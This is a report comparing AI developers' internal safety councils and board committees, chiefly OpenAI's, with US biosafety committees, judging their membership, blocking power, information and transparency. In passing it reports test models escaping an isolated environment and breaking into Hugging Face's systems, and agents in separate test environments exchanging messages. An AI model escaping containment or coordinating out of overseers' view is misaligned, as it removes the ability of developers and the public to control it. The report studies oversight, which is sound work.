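# Independence of AI developers' internal safety councils and board safety committees

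## What internal safety bodies are, and five questions that test their independence

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) mostly rely on their own staff and board members to judge whether their models are dangerous. A reviewing body is any committee, council or officer inside a developer that assesses whether a model is safe to train, use or release. These bodies matter most for frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time, because nobody has yet seen how such models behave in wide use. Governments have started to regulate AI, but OpenAI's chief global affairs officer acknowledged in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that frontier laboratories still largely set their own rules for managing the risks.

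A developer writes those rules into a safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what the developer must do if it finds them. The evaluation group METR introduced the concept in 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had adopted one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model that gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon reaches the "High" threshold, and OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Somebody has to decide whether the test results cross that threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and that person has a lot of discretion in interpreting "sufficiently".

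### Three kinds of reviewing body

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the SSC, along with the full board, can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

Google DeepMind has a council of managers, the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). According to the company's *Responsibility & Safety*, the chief operating officer and a vice president co-chair the RSC, which evaluates projects against the company's AI principles and advises the teams that run them. At Anthropic, one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), oversees compliance with the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

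A company could have all three, and many in older industries do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against practices from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It treats a board risk committee, a management risk committee and an executive risk officer as separate functions. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for the board committee. Only G42, from the United Arab Emirates, did so for the management committee, and only Anthropic for the officer.

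Directors on a board safety committee are somewhat removed from the managers they review, but they work part-time and depend on what those managers tell them. A council of managers knows the projects well, but its members report to the same chief executive as the people whose work they judge. A single officer is clearly accountable, though easier to replace or persuade than a committee.

### When a review can bite

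A reviewing body, whatever its form, has to reach its verdict while somebody can still act on it. A frontier model's lifecycle has four points when this is possible.

Before training, no model exists to test, so reviewers have to rely on forecasts. Most frameworks don't cover this stage. METR found that developers typically schedule tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines an earlier review, in which a developer would give a government regulator evidence of the capabilities and risks it expects, details of its information security, and its testing plans. An internal committee could ask for the same information.

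Training then takes months, during which the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes compulsory tests at these checkpoints and a power to force a pause, for instance if a model matches the best in the world a third of the way through its training run. OpenAI has moved partly towards this. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical" cyber capability, the level at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI paused some training and testing. A month later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which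 a model learns by pursuing rewards.

Internal use comes next. A company's own staff and automated systems may work with a model well before customers do. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One answer was that only the tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence had come first, and another was that the outside tests had finished after that deployment. Lehane wrote that, for Astra, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as its developer intends) before broader internal deployment.

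Safety reviews usually happen at release, when refusing is probably hardest. By then the company has spent the money, and it may have customers waiting. A review at release can also come too late to prevent harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. A committee with power only over public releases could not have stopped that test.

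### What independence means

Independence is the ability to reach and enforce a conclusion that leadership (the chief executive and senior managers) dislikes. A body that depends on leadership for its facts may never reach such a conclusion. A body that can only advise may reach one, but leadership can still go ahead with a launch.

Expertise is different from independence. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI models from human feedback, joined the SSC in September 2026, and few people know more about how such models go wrong. His appointment makes the committee better informed, but it doesn't change what the committee can block or when managers have to brief it. Christiano seems to take a similar view. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he asked the rest of the world to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

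Good faith is also different from independence, since sincere people can work under incentives that bias their judgment. Anthropic gave an example from its own history when it rewrote its framework in February 2026. Williams and Freund recount that under the old version, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Such a rule can go wrong without anyone lying, if people choose the convenient reading of ambiguous test results slightly more often than they should. Stelling and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries separate the people who assess a risk from those who decide whether to take it, so that commercial pressure on the deciders doesn't affect the assessment.

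### The five questions

An outsider can't observe independence directly, but can ask about the arrangements that make it more or less likely:

1. Membership: who sits on the body, who appoints, pays and removes them, and what else do they hold?
2. Power: what can the body block, at which moment, and who can override it?
3. Information and means: what does the body learn, when, and with what staff?
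4. Record: has it ever refused, and what followed?
5. Visibility: what can outsiders verify?

Membership is the easiest to check, using board announcements, committee charters and disclosures of other interests. Sometimes the announcement is enough to show that a body isn't independent. When OpenAI (2024) set up the first version of its SSC, Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors leading it. More often, the problem is that "independent" may mean only that a director has no job at the company. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that two new directors on OpenAI's boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The word hardly applies when the safety body is a single officer. Anthropic announced in 2024 that its post had passed from one co-founder to another. A co-founder has the standing to object to a launch, but presumably also has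 a large stake in its success.

To find out whether a safety body has blocking power, a reader needs the safety framework, the committee's charter and any agreement with regulators. Blocking power is the authority to stop or delay an action, as distinct from advising against it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of staff, recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, and leadership can approve or reject them. Such a rejection is an override, meaning that someone more senior goes ahead despite the reviewers. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve frameworks at least half marks for defining how a go/no-go decision works, but found that executives typically have the final say, so a clear procedure can easily be mistaken for a veto.

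Even real power to block releases can be narrower than it sounds. Fortune (2025) described the SSC as a panel that can halt releases of unsafe systems. That authority covers "safety and security" decisions, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase, as Not For Private Gain complained. OpenAI's safety documents also differ in scope. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, largely concerns externally deployed models, according to the campaigners, while the Preparedness Framework extends to internal use.

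A power to delay a launch is of little use if the people who hold it hear about a problem the day before. Evidence on a safety body's information and means is scattered across the reporting provisions of frameworks, incident reports and whatever a company discloses about staff. Under OpenAI's 2024 update, company leadership briefs the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases. The people under review therefore control the summary, and even an honest summary omits whatever its writers failed to recognise as important. As early as May, before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI team noticed that agents from separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about earlier containment failures, and found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing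 the company.

Reviewers also learn things informally from employees who are willing to talk. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, wrote to the SSC that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but a committee without its own staff would have particular reason to worry about it.

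The best sources on a safety body's record of refusals are sworn testimony and incident investigations, because companies seldom volunteer such details. The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. This is evidence that the committee can delay models. How strong a check it is depends on facts that Kolter's account leaves out, such as how long the delays lasted and how much they affected the business, since leadership can easily accept a delay that has little effect. A record with no refusals is even harder to interpret. The reviewers may approve everything, or the engineers may fix problems early because they expect a refusal.

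Visibility determines how far anyone can trust the answers to the other four questions. The relevant documents are published risk assessments, outside audits and the terms on which a company admits external evaluators. A large amount of published material can reassure readers too easily. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, which Williams and Freund welcome, but they note that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic has since given the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside review of those reports. Promises of access also need checking. Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot program looked much more restrictive.

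Published text can also understate a company's governance. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind named three review councils in one version of its framework but referred only to an "appropriate governance function" in the next. Outsiders lost information, though the councils may have continued as before. The researchers also caution that a company with modest public commitments may have stronger internal governance than one with ambitious commitments.

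### Why compare them with biosafety committees

Scores on the five questions need a benchmark, and the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) is a reasonable one. An IBC is the local committee that must review recombinant and synthetic DNA work at American institutions covered by the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It sits inside the institution whose scientists want to do the work, and it knows the laboratories and the people. The work, like a dangerous AI model, could harm outsiders who have no say in it. So an IBC has the same difficulty telling its own institution no as a developer's reviewing body does.

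Borrowing from biology is not new. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) looked to biosafety for practices that machine-learning researchers might adopt, including a laboratory safety officer, an internal role similar to Anthropic's RSO. It also warned that people in another field may not follow its norms consistently, and that the norms may not do much good even there. That warning still applies, as IBCs have faults of their own.

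The comparison with biosafety committees is weakest on scale. A biosafety committee reviews many fairly small experiments, and if it rejects one, a scientist redesigns the protocol and loses some time. A frontier developer carries out a few very expensive training runs, and a refusal may delay the whole company. Its reviewers therefore face far more pressure and have far fewer chances to make refusal routine. Two refusals in two years might be a lot for a developer's safety body but very few for a biosafety committee, so raw counts don't compare well.

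An AI developer's reviewers can also know less beforehand than a laboratory's. A biologist can usually name the organism and the procedure, whereas a developer discovers some of a model's capabilities only by training it. One approval at the start is therefore not enough for a model, and later reviews matter more than they would in most laboratories. An IBC also applies guidelines that the NIH wrote, while a developer's reviewers mostly apply a framework that their own company wrote and can revise.

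High cost weakens only part of the comparison, though. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* likens approval before a training run to the approval that regulators already require for certain high-risk biological experiments, and notes that companies do a lot of planning and internal checks before such runs. A review could take place during that planning without leaving expensive computers idle. The price of a training run also doesn't make it harder to give a committee seat to an unaffiliated member, someone with no other tie to the institution.

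## The standard of comparison: biosafety committees on paper and in practice

Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) began as a form of self-government. In 1974 a panel of prominent scientists warned that some artificial DNA molecules might prove hazardous, and a conference at Asilomar in California discussed precautions the following year. NIH issued its guidelines in 1976 and left most of the checking to committees inside each institution. A bill backed by Senator Edward Kennedy would have created an independent commission to regulate genetic engineering instead, but the major scientific organisations rallied to defeat it, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022).

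### Who sits on the committee

The current NIH Guidelines, revised in April 2024 (NIH, 2024), cover research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that scientists have spliced together or made chemically. A committee must have at least five members who together can assess the safety of such work. At least two must be unaffiliated with the institution and represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. For these seats, NIH suggests local health officials, members of local government bodies, or people active in medical or environmental concerns.

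Some other seats depend on the type of research. A biological safety officer, who inspects laboratories and investigates accidents, must sit on the committee if the institution works at either of the two highest containment levels, grows cultures of more than ten litres, or uses gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows). Some plant and animal work requires a member who knows how to contain it. NIH recommends a seat for laboratory technical staff, who presumably face much of the exposure when something leaks.

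Committee members may not help review or approve a project if they have worked on it, expect to work on it, or have a direct financial interest in it, though they may still answer the committee's questions. The rule is clear, but it doesn't cover pressure from senior colleagues. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist, told Undark about chairing Virginia Tech's committee while seeking tenure, which required the approval of more senior colleagues. Adelman sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work wasn't good enough, and the conversations could become confrontational. Members do have a small incentive on the other side, since committee service counts towards promotion and tenure at many institutions, according to NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009).

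An institution sets up its own biosafety committee and chooses the members. Under the Alabama College of Osteopathic Medicine's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Charter* (2021), for example, the dean appoints the chair and members, and the biosafety officer, the research director or existing members recommend candidates. NIH's rules on committees set no term of office and don't protect members from removal, so an institution can presumably replace a member whose votes it dislikes. It does have to send NIH a roster every year with a biographical sketch of each member, so there would at least be a record if it replaced many of them.

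### What the committee can block

The committee's power depends on the experiment. The Guidelines have six categories, which run here from the strictest to the loosest.

| Typical experiment | Whose approval it needs | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making a microbe resistant to a drug, if this could compromise control of a disease | The NIH director, after at least 15 days of public comment, and the committee | Before it starts |
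| Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins, such as botulinum | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the committee | Before it starts |
| Putting recombinant DNA into human research participants | The committee for the trial site, plus other regulators | Before it starts |
| Modifying disease-causing agents, and much work with live animals | The committee | Before it starts |
| Work using only harmless bacteria and simple organisms | The committee | The researcher registers it at the start, and approval can follow |
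| Exempt work, such as DNA that is not in any cell, organism or virus | Nobody, under these rules | Not applicable |

NIH defines the start of an experiment as the moment somebody introduces the DNA into an organism, cell or virus. That leaves little room to argue about whether work has begun. A rule about the "internal use" of an AI model would need to be as precise, because otherwise a company could call almost anything a test.

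A committee also can't approve an experiment that the Guidelines don't explicitly cover until NIH has decided what containment the experiment needs. Unfamiliar work therefore requires a decision from outside the institution, even if everyone on the local committee is comfortable with it.

NIH's rules on biosafety committees contain no procedure for a university president to override a refusal, and a researcher may not begin work that needs prior approval without getting it. A president who told the researcher to go ahead anyway would put the university in breach of the rules. But the university can still influence the committee's decisions, because it picks the voting members and may write the procedures they follow.

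NIH's own biosafety committee is a slightly awkward example because its web page, *Institutional Biosafety Committee*, describes it as an advisory body that makes recommendations to the NIH director. The Guidelines also apply to NIH's own experiments, so those should still need the committee's approval. The same committee can therefore have a veto over some work and only an advisory role in the rest.

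If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end funding for the offending project and for other recombinant or synthetic DNA research there. It can also require the institution to get NIH's approval in advance for any or all such projects. An institution that takes NIH money for any research of this kind must follow the rules for all of it, including privately funded work. Anyone may report a breach.

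These are conditions of NIH funding, however, so a company that receives none can usually ignore them. But Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, require anyone doing recombinant DNA research to maintain an IBC, regardless of funding. Separate, legally binding federal regulations cover work with some dangerous pathogens and toxins.

### One experiment, from registration to decision

In August 2026, NIH (2026) published a draft template for committee minutes, with sample entries that show how a review works. In the example, a researcher wants to inject mice with a virus carrying a gene for part of the tetanus toxin. The virus can't reproduce. The gene is active only in cells that make a particular enzyme, so it shouldn't produce any toxin in a worker accidentally pricked by the needle.

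The researcher first decides what containment the work needs, from biosafety level 1 for the least hazardous work to level 4 for the most dangerous pathogens. The researcher then files a signed registration with the committee that lists the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequences, the host animal, the virus that will carry the gene, the protein the gene will produce, and the planned containment. A plan to clone the gene for the complete tetanus toxin would also have to go to NIH, because the toxin's lethal dose is below NIH's threshold of 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight.

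According to Adelman, protocols at Virginia Tech were 50 to 100 pages long. Before the committee met, the chair assigned each protocol to members with relevant expertise, or sent it to someone at another institution if no member had that expertise.

The committee then must meet in person, by phone or by video. Members can read and comment by email, but NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* rules out voting that way, because the public couldn't attend and nobody would be taking minutes. The chair reminds members to declare conflicts. The committee assesses the containment level itself instead of simply accepting the researcher's assessment, and reviews the facilities, procedures and staff training. In NIH's sample, the committee settles on level 2 for the injections and the following 72 hours, then level 1 for housing the mice. It also asks for extra care with needles and restraining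 the animals.

The members then vote. NIH's template has three sample motions: approve the registration as it is, approve it with conditions, or defer it until the researcher provides more information. If there are conditions, someone has to verify that they have been met. For instance, the biological safety officer might inspect the laboratory's safety cabinets before work starts.

None of the sample motions is a refusal. The Guidelines allow for "disapproval", but I suspect committees rarely need it, since they can defer a weak proposal until the researcher fixes it or gives up.

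Counting only outright rejections in the minutes therefore underestimates how often committees stop things. The same is true at AI developers. The delays Zico Kolter described at OpenAI are closer to deferrals than refusals, but may still have mattered.

After a project is approved, a researcher who wants to use a different virus or gene must get the committee's approval before making the change. The safety officer carries out inspections, and the committee periodically reviews ongoing work. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires significant accidents and violations to be reported to NIH within 30 days, and some, such as a clear exposure in a level 2 laboratory, to be reported immediately.

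### How committees have performed

In 2004 the activist Edward Hammond faxed 390 committees to ask for their minutes, which they had to supply on request. Hammond ran the Sunshine Project, which campaigned against biological weapons. Many institutions declined, and some seemed to have no active committee. Hammond told Undark that Utah State University, then a centre of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

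The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* says that fewer than 5% of 439 committees provided an "adequate" level of public oversight. Another press account, preserved in GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), says Hammond evaluated 218 college and university committees by their responses. The totals may differ because the 439 include committees at companies and institutes as well as universities.

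Hammond's method measured openness better than safety, since a committee that ignores a fax may still review experiments carefully. The committees and NIH replied that many universities had misunderstood guidelines that were broad and open to interpretation, and NIH sent two memoranda to clarify them. Their reply is a fair answer to complaints about badly kept minutes, but a poor one if a committee never met.

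Researchers later surveyed hundreds of committees about their procedures, in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Undark reported that many of those that responded were breaking NIH's rules by failing to train their members, and many by approving research through expedited reviews without the full committee. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process to make sure that relevant experiments reached the committee. The real situation was probably worse, because the institutions were reporting on themselves and the worst-run committees seem the least likely to return a questionnaire.

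NIH does sometimes step in. In 2007 it found that Virginia Tech's committee wasn't working properly and made the members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Adelman, who had recently joined, recalled that researchers were used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping" and took some time to adapt. The experience convinced Adelman that a committee can be effective with a committed chair and strong support from the university. This is one case, described by the person who ran the committee, but it suggests that outside pressure can get a failing committee working again.

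Undark repeated Hammond's test on a small scale in the autumn of 2021, asking eight institutions in the New York area for minutes and permission to attend a meeting. After six weeks none had supplied minutes. Four eventually did and invited a reporter to a meeting, and a fifth had its minutes ready after nearly five months. At the three meetings the reporter watched, members had brisk discussions about real safety questions, such as whether one study belonged at level 1 or level 2, so secretive committees don't necessarily review studies carelessly.

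Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, told Undark that weak programmes were rare in her experience, because institutions know how much trouble a weak one can cause. These studies don't settle the matter, because they measured paperwork and responsiveness, not accidents prevented. None of the accounts includes a refusal rate, which would also be useful.

### Boston's second committee

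Boston requires more than NIH does. Research there at biosafety levels 3 and 4 needs approval from both the institution's own IBC and an independent committee convened by the Boston Public Health Commission. The city council also gets 30 days to raise concerns about the highest-risk research, though it had never used this power when Undark reported in 2022. Boston University, which runs a level 4 laboratory in the city, was already posting its committee's minutes voluntarily.

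Even so, the university became the subject of a national dispute in October 2022. Its scientists had combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with the original strain of the COVID-19 virus, and the hybrid killed 80% of the mice they infected. Critics called this reckless. The university replied that its IBC and the city's commission had both approved the work, and that the original strain had killed all of the mice infected with it. Officials at the NIH institute that funds infectious-disease research said they wished the team had told them beforehand. The university answered that it had no obligation to tell them because it had paid for the experiments itself.

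The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. An IBC mainly decides whether a particular laboratory can do an experiment safely, while many critics wanted to know whether anyone should do it at all. A local approval, or even two, doesn't settle that question.

### Committees for hire

An institution doesn't have to run its own committee. Gene therapies and some vaccines use recombinant DNA, so many clinics that run trials need an IBC, and companies now supply these committees. By 2022, three companies maintained more than 1,000 committees between them. One, Clinical Biosafety Services, ran over 500 with 37 full-time employees. It charged clients around $6,000 a year and paid committee members about $150 a meeting. Another, Advarra, aimed to review proposals within six business days.

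NIH's *FAQs on Externally Administered IBCs* sets out the conditions under which an institution may use a biosafety committee run by an outside company. The institution doing the research must register the committee and formally accept its authority. Someone on site must have the power to carry out the committee's directives. The two unaffiliated members must be local to the research site, even if the company is on the other side of the country.

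A company that sells biosafety reviews may lose clients if it gets a reputation for saying no. Daniel Eisenman of Advarra replied that rubber-stamping would ruin the company's reputation and that pay doesn't depend on the committee's decision. That is true of the members' fees, but a client who dislikes a decision can presumably still take next year's contract elsewhere. Unlike in-house reviewers, though, hired reviewers don't have to work alongside the researcher or ask that person to support their promotion. I'm not sure which pressure is worse, and neither Undark nor NIH has published a comparison of decisions by hired and in-house reviewers.

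David Gillum, a past president of the biosafety professionals' association ABSA International, doubted that these committees truly represent the community. Companies had even asked Gillum, a prominent expert in the field, to serve as a community member. Clients may also stop paying attention. In *IBC Site Contact Responsibilities* (2026), the commercial provider Sabai tells its clients that it will handle all correspondence with NIH and that their contact person need not answer NIH's emails. This is convenient, but NIH then hears about the site mainly through a firm that the site pays.

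### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The first change made committees much easier to inspect. Since 1 June 2025, NIH has published the roster of every active committee registered with it, with each member's name and role, and has expected institutions to post the minutes of all new meetings online. Minutes must stay up for at least five years. Institutions may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but not the names of committee members or lead researchers.

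In September 2025, NIH (2025) began a wider effort to modernise biosafety oversight, and critics used it to ask for stronger committees. The campaign group Biosafety Now wanted the new policy to be written into law and IBCs to have better resources, according to a meeting summary from NIH (2026). ABSA International (2026) supported "empowering and professionalizing" the committees while limiting unnecessary paperwork. A white paper, *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), says that biosafety professionals often lack the authority to act decisively.

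The government then took some decisions away from local committees. In July 2026, NIH announced a federal policy that prohibits two categories of research, one of which is "dangerous gain-of-function" work (*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). NIH has paused all projects that might fall into that category until it works out how to apply the policy, and IBCs cannot approve them in the meantime.

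The larger change is a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines. NIH released it on 19 August 2026 in its *Request for Comment* (2026). Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH (2026) had planned to publish a final version in the autumn. The new rules would take effect six months after publication, so the current Guidelines still apply.

The draft would extend oversight from engineered DNA to biohazards, including natural pathogens that cause human disease. It would also work more like a licence, because an institution could do no covered research until NIH approved its written assurance of compliance. Approval of the assurance would last up to four years, and NIH could restrict or withdraw it. Each project's approval would last at most three years, after which the researcher would need a completely new review.

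Institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as they became aware of them. They would also have to post all incident reports online, including those about minor incidents that never go to NIH. The public can currently get incident reports through freedom of information requests.

Some of the changes would loosen the rules. According to NIH's table of changes (2026), one member or a small group could approve certain low-risk work on the committee's behalf, which the current rules forbid. The surveys had found many committees already doing something like this. Committees could also lower the containment level for moderately risky agents without asking NIH. These changes may well be sensible, as they leave committees more time to review dangerous experiments, but they depend on someone first sorting the proposals correctly by risk.

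### Which rules really constrain an institution

The strongest feature of biosafety committees is that researchers need approval before starting work, and the penalty for ignoring this rule can fall on the whole institution. A researcher who ignores the committee puts colleagues' grants at risk, so the administration has its own interest in supporting the committee against a star scientist. That interest is weaker if nobody believes the threat. Cutting off a big university would damage a lot of unrelated research, and Undark described NIH's power to pull funding as existing "at least in theory". Making Virginia Tech redo its reviews was a milder punishment and probably a more credible one.

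Recusal is also a real constraint, and outsiders can now partly check it. The minutes list who attended and who leads each project, so a member who reviewed their own experiment would be fairly easy to spot, but an undeclared shareholding would be much harder to find.

The rule on unaffiliated members is weaker than it looks. NIH doesn't define a quorum, and many committees use a simple majority. On a committee of five, three insiders can therefore meet and approve an experiment with both outsiders absent. NIH recommends but doesn't require that at least one outsider attend. If both attend, the other three can still outvote them, and the minutes don't have to show who said what.

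Outsiders can be useful even without a veto. At the Columbia University meeting that Undark watched, a community member with clinical research experience asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses had adequate procedures to keep them apart. Unaffiliated members are there to raise such questions, but this one took expertise, which is a reason not to judge committees too harshly when their community members are scientists.

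Enforcement is the other weak point. Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, told Undark in 2022 that the agency didn't audit committees because that "isn't really our role as a funder". An older NIH compliance letter had announced site visits for the coming year, so the agency seems to have once taken a more active view. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic, argued that an independent federal agency should do the monitoring, because the present system leaves each institution to judge its own research. Ebright had served on the Rutgers committee for 20 years and thought it worked well.

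The draft policy would fix only some of these problems. It would explicitly give the two outsiders votes and extend recusal to "any other conflict of interest", which might cover a case like Adelman's. But it would still only recommend that a quorum include an outsider, and the institution would still choose everyone on the committee.

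## OpenAI: who sits on the Safety and Security Committee and what it can block

OpenAI has two main review bodies. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of staff who advise management, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) consists of directors who oversee what management does with that advice. The SSC has become more independent since OpenAI created it in 2024, and agreements with two states now confirm that it can halt a release, but most of its members also sit on the board of the company they review.

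### Three versions of the committee

Six of the nine original members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee worked for the company. In May 2024 OpenAI appointed four directors, including Sam Altman, and five of its own technical leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and could only make recommendations to the full board.

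One recommendation was to set up independent oversight. In September 2024 OpenAI rebuilt the SSC without Altman, board chair Bret Taylor or the staff members. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair. Three directors stayed on: Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. The committee shared its power to delay releases with the full board, so it is unclear what would happen if the committee wanted a delay and the board didn't.

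The committee could have lost its place a year later, when OpenAI restructured to make it easier to raise money. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after prompting from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company, and the SSC remained a committee of the Foundation's board.

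The agreements with the two states describe the committee's powers in more detail than OpenAI had, but they may have added few new ones. Kolter said in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that the agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had.

### From test results to a decision

The Preparedness Framework sets out who decides whether a model is safe to deploy. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI describes a process with five main steps:

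1. Staff run automated tests and send the SAG a report on the model's capabilities.
2. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. It can ask for deeper testing first, such as trials with outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards. The SAG then recommends deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.
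5. The SSC can review that decision and demand reports from management. "Where necessary", the board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

Management controls the first four steps. It appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year and can stay only if management reappoints them. Management can also decide without the SAG, because the framework explicitly denies the group any power to "filibuster". The SAG does make the final decision on whether the framework covers a borderline model, and a model outside the framework skips the whole process. But this power isn't a veto over a launch.

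An override would at least leave a record inside the company, because OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary, with some limits for highly sensitive information.

The SSC comes last, and nothing in the framework requires its approval before a launch. If the SSC doesn't act, the launch can go ahead under the framework, whereas an experiment that needs a biosafety committee's prior approval can't start until the committee approves it. Practice may be stricter. In testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter mentioned requests for more data before a "final review", which suggests that the committee normally looks at important models before their public release.

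The framework is also out of date. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI promised that the new framework would bring together its safeguards across training and deployment. No replacement seems to have appeared. The latest posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page on 10 November didn't include one. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its protections from research to release, but this doesn't appear to be a new framework.

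The April 2025 version of the framework therefore still seems to be in force, although it doesn't reflect that OpenAI now has two boards or that the SSC itself can halt a release. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical" capability, but its model Astra reached that level before the update.

It isn't clear that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) controls the rules it is supposed to enforce. In 2024 OpenAI promised an integrated safety framework that the committee would approve. But under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and management decides on them. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to present material updates to the SSC "for oversight", which sounds weaker than approval. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also receives these updates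 and oversees the risks the framework covers for European purposes. The SSC may have more say in private, but under the published frameworks management can change the standards that the committee holds it to.

The process also depends on the people who carry out the assessments. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insists that the team still exists.

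### The California memorandum

OpenAI's strongest public commitments about the SSC are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), in which OpenAI made promises about its new structure and California agreed not to object to the restructuring. Six of its paragraphs directly concern the committee's independence.

**Paragraph 8** requires the company's board to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when it decides safety and security issues. The rule also covers decisions that SSC members make in that role. It is stricter than the usual duty of a PBC's directors, who balance profit against purpose. But it is hard to enforce, because a permitted reason can often lead a director to the same decision as a financial motive would. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director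 could sincerely believe that a quick release does that, perhaps because it speeds up medical research or keeps a less careful rival from taking the lead.

Under Paragraph 9, the SSC stays in the nonprofit and is to receive "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security, created by a contract between the Foundation and the company. This should be stronger than the power of review in the Preparedness Framework, because a company that needs approval can't act first and wait for an objection. But the right must also be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. If the SSC reviewed only major launches in 2025, the company could argue that the approval right covers only those.

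Paragraph 10 requires the SSC's chair to be a director of the Foundation but not of the company. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives everything the company regularly shares with its board, plus any additional information the board gets about AI safety and security. This makes the chair less dependent on briefings that managers prepare for the SSC. However, if managers miss a problem or keep it from the company's board, the chair won't learn of it this way. Paragraph 10 doesn't give the SSC's other members the same rights.

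Paragraph 11 gives the SSC its clearest blocking power. The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. It can therefore act without first establishing that ambiguous test results cross a threshold. It could also keep requiring the stricter safeguards if management relaxed them, which the Preparedness Framework allows, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections.

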